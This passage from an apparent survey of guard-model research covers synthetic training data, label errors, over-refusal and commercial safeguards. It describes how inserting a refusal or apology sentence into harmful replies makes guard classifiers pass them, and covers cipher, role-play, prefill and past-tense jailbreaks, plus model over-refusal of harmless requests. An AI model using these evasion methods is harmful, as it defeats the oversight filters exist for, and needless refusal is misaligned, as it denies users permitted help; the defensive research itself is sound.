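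Pletenev and colleagues worked in the other direction, using Llama 3, Qwen3 and a third model to turn neutral text toxic. They altered the models' internal activations to suppress refusal, then trained a rewriting model on pairs of generated toxic text and neutral originals. Its combined score was lower than with human-written toxic text, by 4.6 to 11% when the neutral text came from the dataset used for the human-written pairs and by 25 to 33% when it came from negative film reviews.

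They attribute the loss to a narrow vocabulary of insults. The human-written text contained 390 different insults, and the generated sets had between 293 and 386. The generated text was also more repetitive. The most common swear word in Qwen3-32B's text appeared 15,413 times, compared with 6,080 times for the most common one in the human text.

The number of different insults can't be the whole explanation. A set based on film reviews had 386, almost as many as the human text, but scored far lower than the best generated set, which had only 310. Models trained on the film-review set lost most of their points for failing to preserve meaning, probably because adding insults to an already negative review often changes what it means. Repetition may explain the smaller losses. Refusals are an unlikely cause because the researchers had suppressed them. A model that will write abuse therefore doesn't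 necessarily write it the way people do.

Generating the neutral half of each pair is easier. In earlier work that Pletenev and colleagues describe, models trained on human toxic text and generated neutral rewrites did about as well as those trained on fully human data. ToxiGAN similarly uses the language model only for the neutral sentences.

### More generators or more text

If repetition is the problem, using several generators should help, because they tend to repeat different patterns. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training DeBERTa-v3, a small classifier, on different selections from PersonaHate.

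| Number of texts | Generators | Identity groups | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 64.5 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 1 | 70.8 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 34 | 72.6 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 72.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 34 | 74.7 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5 | 76.4 |
| 51,000 | 1 | 34 | 76.5 |
| 67,000 | 8 | 34 | 77.6 |

With 10,000 texts about five groups, using eight generators instead of one raised F1 by about four points, to 76.4. That was as high as the score from one generator with five times as much text about all 34 groups. A developer with a fixed budget may gain more from adding a second or third generator than from producing more text with the first.

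Covering more groups also helped, adding about two points when the number of texts and generators was fixed. The paper's headline figure of 10.2 points matches a comparison between 2,000 texts about one group and 10,000 texts about 34, so it also includes the effect of having more data.

HarmAug used a single generator for its requests, and the improvement depended on which model was used. Gemma, the smallest of six candidates, raised average AUPRC by 4.0 points, while the other five raised it by 1.6 to 2.6. Lee and colleagues compared the generators on the same four benchmarks that supply their main result, so a developer who picks a generator without such a test should expect a gain in the lower range. The benefit also tapered off as they increased the number of generated requests from 20,000 to 100,000, which they attribute to redundancy.

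### Errors inherited with the labels

Generated text needs labels, and other models usually supply them. PersonaHate's six judge models matched the human label on 276 of the 281 texts on which all three annotators agreed, but on only about 72 of the other 119. These labels give a detector dependable training examples of obvious hate, but they are unreliable for the borderline cases where moderators most need help.

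HarmAug relies on one labeller, Llama Guard 3. Its method is called distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the output of a larger one (the teacher). With 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the settings that Lee and colleagues chose give the student this target for each example:

target = ½ × teacher's verdict + ½ × label

WildGuardMix comes with its own labels, but the label for generated text is just the teacher's verdict again. Suppose the teacher mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one. If the request comes from WildGuardMix and is labeled correctly, the target is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, so the label offsets half of the mistake. If the request is generated, the target is 0, and the student learns the mistake in full.

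The damage from labeling errors depends on their pattern. If a teacher mislabels 10% of harmful requests at random, nine out of ten similar examples still have the right label, and the student can learn the general rule. If the same 10% are all requests that use a certain kind of financial jargon, every example of that kind has the wrong label, and generating more of them reinforces the mistake.

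A student model can still outperform its teacher. HarmAug's classifier had an average AUPRC of 83.6, compared with 77.2 for its teacher, Llama Guard 3. It was already ahead before Lee and colleagues added the generated text, probably because the labels in WildGuardMix corrected some of the teacher's errors.

But the student also copied the teacher's judgment closely. Lee and colleagues trained another model to write prompts that would get harmful replies, using the student's scores as the reward. The student's scores averaged 0.83, and the teacher's scores for the finished prompts averaged 0.82. When they used two older detectors for the reward instead, the detectors' scores averaged 0.84 and the teacher's averaged 0.00.

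Both models also did badly on CipherChat, an attack that disguises requests and replies as character codes, with AUPRC below 50. The student may have inherited this weakness from the teacher, but the two could also have failed independently if both had seen few encoded requests. After further training on ordinary examples mixed with 25 encoded requests and replies, the student's AUPRC on the attack rose above 90, while the teacher still had difficulty after the same training.

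Errors can also go undetected when the same models label both the training and test data. The three models that labelled ExpGuard's training data also supplied the first labels for its specialist test, and experts checked only the financial part of that test. If all three models misread a medical term, a guard model that learned their mistake would have its wrong answer marked correct.

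## What false signals do classifiers learn from refusals and generator habits?

A classifier can learn the wrong rule even when every label in its dataset is correct. Suppose a developer uses two models to write replies to harmful prompts. A safety-tuned model writes the harmless replies, most of them refusals, and a less restricted model writes the harmful ones, much as in HarmAug and ExpGuard. The classifier is meant to detect harmful content, but on this data it could do just as well by learning which model wrote the reply or whether the reply sounds like a refusal. Either shortcut fails when a harmful reply has the style or wording of the harmless ones, or the reverse.

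### Refusals that are never harmful

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, looked for this problem in two datasets that developers use to train guard models. WildGuardMix is the training data for WildGuard. GR-Train is the training data for GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Both have separate labels for whether a reply is a refusal and whether it is harmful. These are the counts for replies to harmful prompts:

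| Reply | WildGuardMix, unharmful | WildGuardMix, harmful | GR-Train, unharmful | GR-Train, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10,651 | **0** | 19,636 | 114 |
| Not a refusal | 2,294 | 8,341 | 2,833 | 20,491 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labeled "harmful". A classifier that labeled every refusal unharmful and everything else harmful would be right on 89.2% of the WildGuardMix replies and 93.2% of those in GR-Train, without checking the content for harm.

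The cell is empty partly because of how the dataset defines a refusal. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) told annotators to label a reply as compliance if it declines and then gives the answer, which puts it in the bottom row. A harmful refusal is still possible under their rules, because a reply that does part of a request and declines the rest counts as a refusal. But the shortcut depends on how many harmful replies in either row contain refusal wording, which the four counts don't show.

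The way Rao and colleagues collected replies may also have left clues about which model wrote them. They sent each prompt to the same eight models, including three "uncensored" ones, with an instruction to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labelled the replies, and the researchers recategorized any that didn't match the instruction. If a safety-tuned model refused when told to comply, its reply ended up among the refusals, so the less restricted models probably wrote more than their share of the harmful replies. For a small group of prompts that combined several requests, the researchers used GPT-4 for the refusals and other models for the harmful replies, because GPT-4 tended to refuse.

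A model that assigns labels may make the imbalance worse. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 model judges two copies of the same reply, one with an apology in front, and asked which was safer. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time. Eight other judges also favored it, while Command R usually preferred the copy without the apology and Command R Plus nearly always called a tie. The effect was smaller when the two replies came from different models, where adding an apology to one model's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points.

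These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and choosing between two replies is a different task from labelling one. Still, a judge with this bias could label a harmful reply as harmless because it includes an apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed most with people did not necessarily resist such tricks. In a sample from WildGuardMix, GPT-4's labels matched human annotators' labels 95% of the time on whether a reply was a refusal, but only 82% of the time on whether it was harmful.

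### Adding a refusal to a harmful reply

A pattern in the training data doesn't prove that a classifier uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found a word pattern that raised the odds of one label tenfold in a dataset of sentence pairs. They then had a language model remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and found that neither of the two classifiers they tested relied on it. They also found that apologetic refusals almost perfectly predicted the preferred answer in the safety part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score replies, but they didn't test whether any model uses that pattern.

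Feng and colleagues tested for use by inserting a refusal sentence into replies that people had already judged harmful, leaving the prompt and the harmful text unchanged. They tried three refusal sentences, one at a time, and three control sentences: a neutral introduction, a remark about safety and an unrelated fact. Their measure is the detection failure rate:

detection failure rate = (harmful replies that the guard flags as they are but passes after at least one of the three insertions) / (all harmful replies)

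The table gives the results for 282 harmful replies from WildGuard's test set, with the sentence at the start of the reply.

| Guard | Training data | With refusal sentences (%) | With control sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72 | 0.71 |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | GR-Train | 21.71 | 4.98 |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | GR-Train | 15.96 | 5.67 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | Undisclosed | 18.09 | 4.61 |
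| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Undisclosed | 6.38 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.87 | 4.96 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Undisclosed | 6.03 | 3.90 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8B | Aegis2.0 | 5.57 | 5.28 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | Aegis2.0 with reasoning added | 4.93 | 3.55 |

WildGuard's 37.72% understates the problem, because the guard flagged only 67.4% of the harmful replies before the refusal sentences were added. The added sentences made it miss more than half of those. A test on unaltered replies would not have revealed this weakness. WildGuard had an F1 of 75.9 on them, slightly better than the 74.0 of the larger Nemotron guard, which the refusal sentences hardly affected.

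The effect grew as the refusal became more complete. WildGuard's failure rate was 4.6% with only a statement of inability, 21.4% when the sentence also mentioned the request, and 37.7% with an apology added. Mentioning the request without refusing had no effect.

The refusal didn't have to come first to mislead the classifier. On the Aegis2.0 test set, WildGuard failed 54.8% of the time when the refusal sentence came at the start of the reply and 59.4% when it came at the end. The shortcut therefore differs from shallow alignment in chat models, which mostly affects the first few tokens.

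When an inserted sentence changes a guard's verdict on harm, the guard does not always misclassify the whole reply as a refusal. WildGuard classifies harm and refusal separately, and its refusal verdict also changed in only 61.6% of these cases. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the figure was 18.6%.

### What the comparison between guards can prove

Feng and colleagues changed only the inserted sentence, so their experiment shows that the sentence causes the guard to change its verdict. The control sentences show that not just any extra text has this effect, at least for the guards with a large gap between the two columns. It is harder to establish why some guards are so sensitive to refusals.

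Training data is a plausible reason. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of the same name that includes 5,200 safe replies generated by Gemma-2-27B. The developers had the model use several strategies, such as declining, offering other help, explaining the possible consequences and moving to a safer topic. Training a guard on these replies exposes it to many safe examples that don't look like stock refusals, so refusal wording is a less complete guide to safety.

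However, Aegis2.0 does not appear to deliberately include harmful replies that contain refusals, because Ghosh and colleagues also treat refusals as safe. The dataset does supply more varied harmless replies. If its training data explains why the Nemotron guards did well, that variety is the more likely cause.

The nine guards also differ in their base models, sizes and training methods. Size alone seems to matter, since in the three families with two sizes, the smaller guard's failure rate averaged 6 to 7.5 points higher across two test sets and three positions. The small Llama Guard did slightly worse than the large GuardReasoner, even though GuardReasoner's training data had an almost empty cell.

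A better test would be to train the same guard with and without the varied safe replies. Ghosh and colleagues trained such a pair but compared only ordinary accuracy. On their test set, the F1 for replies was 86.6 with the 5,200 examples and 87.6 without them. These scores provide little evidence about the shortcut, since WildGuard also does well on ordinary tests. Feng and colleagues tested released guards but did not retrain any with the missing combination added, so the link between that missing combination and the failures remains a well-supported hypothesis.

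### Habits of the generator

Refusing is only one of the habits that can identify a generator. Zhang and colleagues examined the model-written texts in HateBench and found that GPT-4's were coherent but often formulaic, while those from OPT, an older open model, contained unfinished text, forum-style replies and fragments of the prompt. Some of the researchers' own generators put their text in quotation marks or added character names and stage directions, and another, DeepSeek's model, sometimes included its reasoning. The researchers removed these leftovers to make the format consistent.

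Cleaning the format doesn't remove a generator's vocabulary or tone, which can still predict the label if some generators write more of the hateful text than others. In PersonaHate, the open models' replies were about four times as likely to be hateful as the commercial models'. Zhang and colleagues balanced their training set by label and target group, but they don't mention balancing it by generator. If they drew the texts in each category at random, roughly 55% of the open models' texts in the training set would be hateful, compared with 19% of the commercial models'. A detector could then treat a commercial model's style as a sign that a text is harmless. Nobody has tested whether detectors trained on PersonaHate do this, and the calculation shows only that style and label are probably correlated in the training set.

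Llama Guard 3's performance on HateBench varied by target group, with an F1 of 92.8 for texts about Christians, 73.8 for those about men and 63.5 for those about straight people. The generators may have used more recognizable phrases for some groups, or the guard may have had few training examples about others. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Adding examples about a neglected group helps but may not be enough. For each of 12 groups on which Qwen2.5-0.5B did badly, Zhang and colleagues trained a copy of the model on about 2,000 texts about that group. The average F1 rose from 28.1 to 55.6. One copy trained on all 67,000 texts about 34 groups reached 79.9. For texts about men, the specialized training raised F1 only from 38.5 to 41.1, while the full set raised it to 84.5. The full set was more than 30 times as large, so its advantage may come from the amount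 of text as well as from what a detector learns about one group from texts about others.

### Changing the data

The most direct way to fill an empty cell is to add harmful replies that contain refusal wording. The nearest evidence that this would work comes from Ravuru and Srivastava, who used a similar method on a classifier of toxic online comments. They identified features that the classifier relied on, many of them mentions of a demographic group. For each feature, they took equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments with and without it, then retrained the classifier's last layer on these comments. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of group and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

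That method selects from existing examples, and WildGuardMix has no harmful refusals to select. A developer would have to write some or insert refusals into harmful replies already in the dataset. The insertions should vary in wording and position, since a guard could otherwise learn to treat the inserted sentence as a sign of harm. Genuine refusals also have to stay in the data, or the guard may start flagging them.

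The same principle applies to prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard whose training data pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic. The paired prompts share alarming vocabulary but differ in what the user wants, so the guard can't classify them by keyword alone. The developers also included both harmful and harmless prompts in all 46 languages, because a guard that saw translations only of harmful prompts could learn to treat a language as a sign of harm. The smaller version had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts. Those scores reflect the whole training process, so they don't show how much the pairs contributed. The guard also doesn't classify replies, where the refusal shortcut occurs.

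Using several generators makes any one model's habits less prominent, which may partly explain why it helped in PersonaHate. But a classifier can still use a text's source as a clue to its label unless each generator supplies both harmful and harmless examples. Aegis2.0 has varied replies, but Gemma wrote the 5,200 added safe ones and Mistral-7B wrote the rest, so a guard could learn to treat Gemma's style as a sign of safety. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset needs replies from more models.

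Developers also need test data written by people, because model-written test data may share patterns with the training data and overstate the gains, as HateBench may have done for PersonaHate. Human-written data will reveal the refusal shortcut only if it includes harmful texts with refusal wording, so a classifier that screens chatbot replies also needs a test that inserts such wording into harmful texts.

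### Suppressing the shortcut inside a guard

A developer who can't retrain a guard may be able to disable the parts that carry the shortcut. Feng and colleagues gave every attention head and feed-forward neuron in the guard an on–off switch, then trained only the switches. For most guards, the training examples were 300 cases in which a refusal sentence had changed a correct verdict and 150 ordinary replies. They trained the switches so that the parts left on would reproduce the guard's normal verdicts and the parts switched off, run on their own, would reproduce its mistakes, with a penalty for switching off too many. The researchers then permanently removed the switched-off parts, 0.7 to 8.6% of the total.

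They applied this to the seven guards outside the Aegis2.0 group, with these average results on WildGuard's test set:

| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection failure rate, refusal at the start | 16.39 | 3.44 |
| Detection failure rate, refusal in the middle | 7.66 | 2.28 |
| Detection failure rate, refusal at the end | 12.17 | 2.82 |
| F1 on unaltered replies | 75.26 | 74.96 |
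| Recall on unaltered replies | 71.63 | 76.70 |

The switches had trained only on refusals at the start, but the improvement carried over to new positions and to BeaverTails, a dataset not used in the training. The average failure rate on BeaverTails fell from 17.00% to 4.00%. The five guards that classify refusals could still recognize genuine ones, with an average F1 of 86.6, down from 87.1.

After the repair, the small Llama Guard's recall rose from 64.2% to 77.3%, but its F1 fell slightly, which implies that its precision dropped from about 70% to 56%. Some of its lower failure rate may come from flagging more replies in general. The repair worked less well for the small GuardReasoner, which still failed 11.7% of the time. The tests after the repair used the same three refusal sentences as the training, so they don't show whether the repair works against other wordings.

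### What a dataset's documentation should record

Feng and colleagues could count the four combinations because WildGuardMix and GR-Train label refusal and harm separately. Other developers could make such problems visible before anyone trains a guard by recording:

- The number of replies in each combination of refusal and harm, with separate counts for harmful and harmless prompts.
- The rule for replies that decline and then comply, or that decline only part of a request, along with the number of harmful replies that contain refusal wording anywhere.
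- Which model wrote each reply, what instruction it received, and how many harmful and harmless replies each model contributed.
- What the developers did with unwanted refusals. They may have deleted them, kept them as harmless examples or moved them to another category, and the numbers should be available for each generator and target group.
- Who or what assigned the labels, and how often people agreed with them on replies that contain refusal wording.
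- The detection failure rate of a guard trained on the data, with control sentences for comparison.

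## What makes a model's safety depend less on framing?

A developer can defend against framing by changing the safety training data or the wording of the sample refusals, or by adding filters that check the prompt, the reply as the model writes it, or the finished reply. Each defence relies on different information, which suggests when it should work.

| Where the defence acts | Framing it should withstand | Framing it may miss |
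|---|---|---|
| Training data | Kinds that appear in the training examples | New kinds |
| Form of the sample refusals | Alarming words in a harmless request | Harmless words in a harmful request |
| Prompt, before generation | Wrappers that leave the request recognizable | Prompts whose harm becomes clear only in the reply |
| Reply, during generation | Role-play and prefill, once harmful content starts to appear | Replies that seem harmless until late |
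| Finished reply | Any frame that leaves the harmful content in plain words | Replies that are harmful only in light of the prompt |

### Changing what the model learns

Developers can make a model resist a known bypass by training it on examples of that bypass. This worked for past-tense requests, harmful quizzes and prefilled responses, but the past-tense training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. None of these experiments showed protection against other kinds of framing.

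Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed the form of the sample refusals that models learn from. A typical sample refusal opens with a stock statement that the model can't help, then gives reasons. The statement is much the same for every harmful request, so a model may learn to produce it whenever a request contains words such as "shoot" or "blow up". The reasons depend more on what the user asked for.

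To test this, Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, rewriting the refusals in several ways. They measured compliance on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and on harmless requests that look dangerous. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with the two harmful sets in that order:

| Sample refusals | Llama: harmful requests granted (%) | Llama: harmless requests answered (%) | Mistral: harmful requests granted (%) | Mistral: harmless requests answered (%) |
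|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reasons | 2 and 2 | 40 | 1 and 0 | 52 |
| Reasons, then statement | 2 and 4 | 56 | 3 and 2 | 60 |
| Statement only | 3 and 2 | 46 | 5 and 1 | 55 |
| Reasons only | 2 and 6 | 65 | 4 and 6 | 76 |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4 and 5 | 75 | 6 and 8 | 84 |

Removing the refusal statement cut over-refusal from 60% to 35% in Llama and from 48% to 24% in Mistral. The Llama model trained on full refusals declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained only on the reasons gave the steps. Moving the statement to the end instead of removing it achieved more than half of the improvement in Llama. The tradeoff was a small rise in harmful compliance, most visible on MaliciousInstruct.

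On four benchmarks that include jailbreak prompts, removing the statement barely changed the average attack success rate, which was 20% with reasons alone and 21% with full refusals in Llama, and 15% and 16% in Mistral. Removing the reasons instead raised it to 25% in Llama and 27% in Mistral. The reasons therefore seem to provide some protection against attacks, while the statement mostly adds over-refusal.

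Without the statement, average scores on six tests of general ability changed by less than a point, although Llama's score on one of them, MMLU, fell by almost six. The models were small and had no earlier safety tuning, so the effect could differ in a commercial model, which also goes through reinforcement learning. Safe completion changes the training target further by scoring the content of the reply.

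### When harmful requests are rare

A filter outside the model doesn't depend on the model to refuse, but it has to screen a great many harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 5,000 harmless ones, or about 53 for each harmful request caught.

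| Share of requests that are harmful | False-alarm rate (%) | Harmful requests caught per million | Harmless requests flagged per million | Harmless requests flagged for each harmful one caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 95 | 5,000 | 53 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 95 | 500 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 9,500 | 4,950 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 475,000 | 2,500 | 0.005 |

The last row resembles a benchmark in which half the examples are harmful. The filter's F1 there would be 97%, but in the first row its precision is 1.9% and its F1 is below 4%. Raising its recall to 99% would catch four more harmful requests per million and still leave about 51 false alarms for each harmful request caught. When harmful requests are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate improves precision far more than raising recall does.

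### Checking prompts and finished replies

Applications can differ in how many false alarms are acceptable. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team that classifies text as safe, unsafe or controversial. To find controversial examples, the team trained models on different proportions of safe and unsafe text and looked for examples that the models classified differently. An application can run the guard in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

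The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, has a published average F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks, counting whichever mode scored higher on each. The best competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen, averages 87.0. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen. A developer who has to choose one mode in advance should expect the lower figure, unless the application's policy closely matches one mode.

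Qwen3Guard's training data contains more than 1.19 million examples. Some are paired requests with the same sentence pattern, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, which should make the guard less dependent on wording. The unsafe replies may carry a different false signal, because the team generated them with base models, which could have a recognizable style. Judging by Feng and colleagues' tests, the refusal-cue shortcut is weak in Qwen3Guard.

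Vendors publish most comparisons of guards, often without speed or cost. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, independently tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were specialized guards and others were general chat models with instructions to act as filters. This table includes the leader in detection for each task and some notable alternatives:

| Task | System | Type | Detected (%) | False alarms (%) | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
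|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Specialized | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.19 | $0.129 |
| Harmful prompts | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5 | 0.3 | 0.72 | $0.064 |
| Harmful replies | Ministral 3B | General | 96.1 | 6.9 | 0.44 | $0.014 |
| Harmful replies | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Specialized | 95.8 | 0.0 | 0.13 | $0.086 |
| Harmful replies | GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4 | 0.0 | 1.12 | $0.950 |
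| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialized | 95.3 | 81.9 | 0.21 | Free tier |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | Specialized | 95.6 | 14.4 | 0.21 | Free tier |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialized | 92.1 | 0.3 | 0.21 | $0.019 |

The best specialized and general systems detect harmful content about equally well in plainly worded prompts and replies, but the specialized ones are faster. Cost depends heavily on how a company runs the guard. For example, processing many prompts at once cuts Qwen3Guard's cost from $0.129 to $0.004 per thousand prompts.

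The false-alarm rates of zero come from tests too small to show whether a filter would work when harmful requests are rare. Each test had 300 harmless examples, and Waibl and colleagues chose unambiguous ones. No false alarms among 300 examples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and repeating the test on the same examples doesn't narrow that range. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, a 1% rate would mean about 105 false alarms for each harmful request caught.

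Framed requests were harder to classify. Waibl and colleagues put both harmful and harmless requests into jailbreak wrappers and counted a flag on a harmless one as a false alarm. The median false-alarm rate was 50.4% for specialized detectors and 14.2% for general models. Role-play wrappers make chat models refuse less often, even when the request is harmless. Many specialized detectors make the opposite mistake and flag wrapped requests whether or not they are harmful.

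General models did better but were far from reliable. GPT-5.4 detected 86.4% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the harmless wrapped prompts, while GPT-5.2 detected 90.5% and wrongly flagged 15.9%. Newer or larger models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, but their detection rates were within about one percentage point of each other. For the hardest of the 13 attack techniques, the median detection rate across all systems was 11.6%.

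These false-alarm rates don't apply directly to the base-rate example, since few ordinary users put harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. They matter more to novelists and game designers, whose normal requests can resemble those wrappers. The jailbreak results come from a single run, and the benchmark doesn't cover attacks spread over several turns. The general models also had instructions to look for harm, not prompt injection, which may explain why none detected more than 69.2% of injections.

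A filter that checks only finished replies can ignore the framing and classify the content. But chat replies usually appear as the model writes them, so the filter must either delay the whole reply or classify it after the user has read it.

### Checking a reply as the model writes it

A second version of Qwen3Guard uses a small classifier attached to the guard's network to check each token as the chat model produces it, so the application can stop a reply as soon as harmful content appears. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, this version is modestly less accurate than the one that reads complete text. Red flag tokens serve a similar purpose inside the chat model.

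Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such filters in commercial use. It trains its constitutional classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a constitution, a written list of what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first practical version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

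That version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it. To reduce computation, they added a lightweight first check that sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. The first check can tolerate many false alarms because flagged exchanges get a second check instead of a refusal.

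In the final system, the first check is a probe that reads hidden states the chat model has already calculated, so it costs almost nothing to run. It passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, which combines two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two make partly different mistakes.

Training a probe to judge unfinished replies poses a problem. The labels apply to whole exchanges, so a harmful exchange with a harmless beginning would teach the probe to flag that beginning. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens to smooth out isolated spikes, then weight each position's training error:

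weight at a position = exp(score there) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

If three positions have scores of −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight, so the harmless beginning hardly affects training. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the probe's most confident false alarm, which training then corrects.

Anthropic paid people to attack four versions of the filter with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

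| Filter | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused (%) | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

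The savings are clear, but the ranking on robustness is based on very few failures. If the final system were no more robust than the first, there would be about a one in eight chance of it having at most one failure in 198,000 attempts. Together, the three systems that judge the reply in context had eight failures in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the first system. This is better evidence that context helps. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

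None of the paid testers found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions at half detail or better. Experts outside the paid program did find attacks on the two-classifier version that worked across the target questions, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Attacks can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues examined two that cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

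The final system refused 0.05% of real traffic, so its false-alarm rate can't have been much higher than that. If it also caught 95% of harmful requests, then in the base-rate example it would raise at most about five false alarms for each harmful request it caught. But an average over all traffic doesn't show whose requests are refused. In a separate test, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

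In the small open models that Kwon and Chua et al. studied, the harm signal in the hidden states stayed high under persona prompts and prefill but fell when requests were reworded. A probe that reads this signal should therefore work better against persona prompts and prefill than against rewording. An external classifier adds some protection because it doesn't depend on the chat model's hidden states.

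According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's filters also have two stages, but the first detects a topic, such as biology, rather than a likely jailbreak. Framing a request as fiction doesn't change its topic, so a topic filter may withstand role-play well. However, a topic filter also sends more legitimate requests to the second stage, which uses more compute.

### Safeguards on current models

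A low refusal rate in one system doesn't guarantee a low rate in the next. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with cautiously set safeguards that covered cybersecurity as well as biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, including some harmless ones. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many requests, but it suggests much more interference.

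A flagged request usually goes to a less capable Claude model instead of being refused, so a false alarm does less harm, though still some. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and 17.6% of those that its safeguards sent to Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. Some of the gap may be because the diverted tasks were harder. On GPQA Diamond, the safeguards reduced Fable 5's accuracy from 93.18% to 55.56%.

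Anthropic said that starting with a very broad biology classifier let it release the model weeks or months earlier. With expert advice, it then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses it allows in more detail. The change cut biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Without a matching figure for harmful requests caught, we can't tell whether the classifier became more accurate or just more permissive.

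Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. That is weak evidence that it would block new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Fable 5.1's safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cybersecurity tasks.

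Anthropic tells its users that the filters on Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. This should help when the harmful part of a request is outside the latest message, but text the user never wrote can also trigger the filters.

Anthropic now relies on these filters to decide who can use its strongest models for what. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organizations working in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

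On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had recently paused general releases of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). In June, when a classifier was imprecise, Anthropic had instead released the model and accepted more false alarms. The pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) attributes that delay mainly to work on securing the model's weights and improving its alignment.
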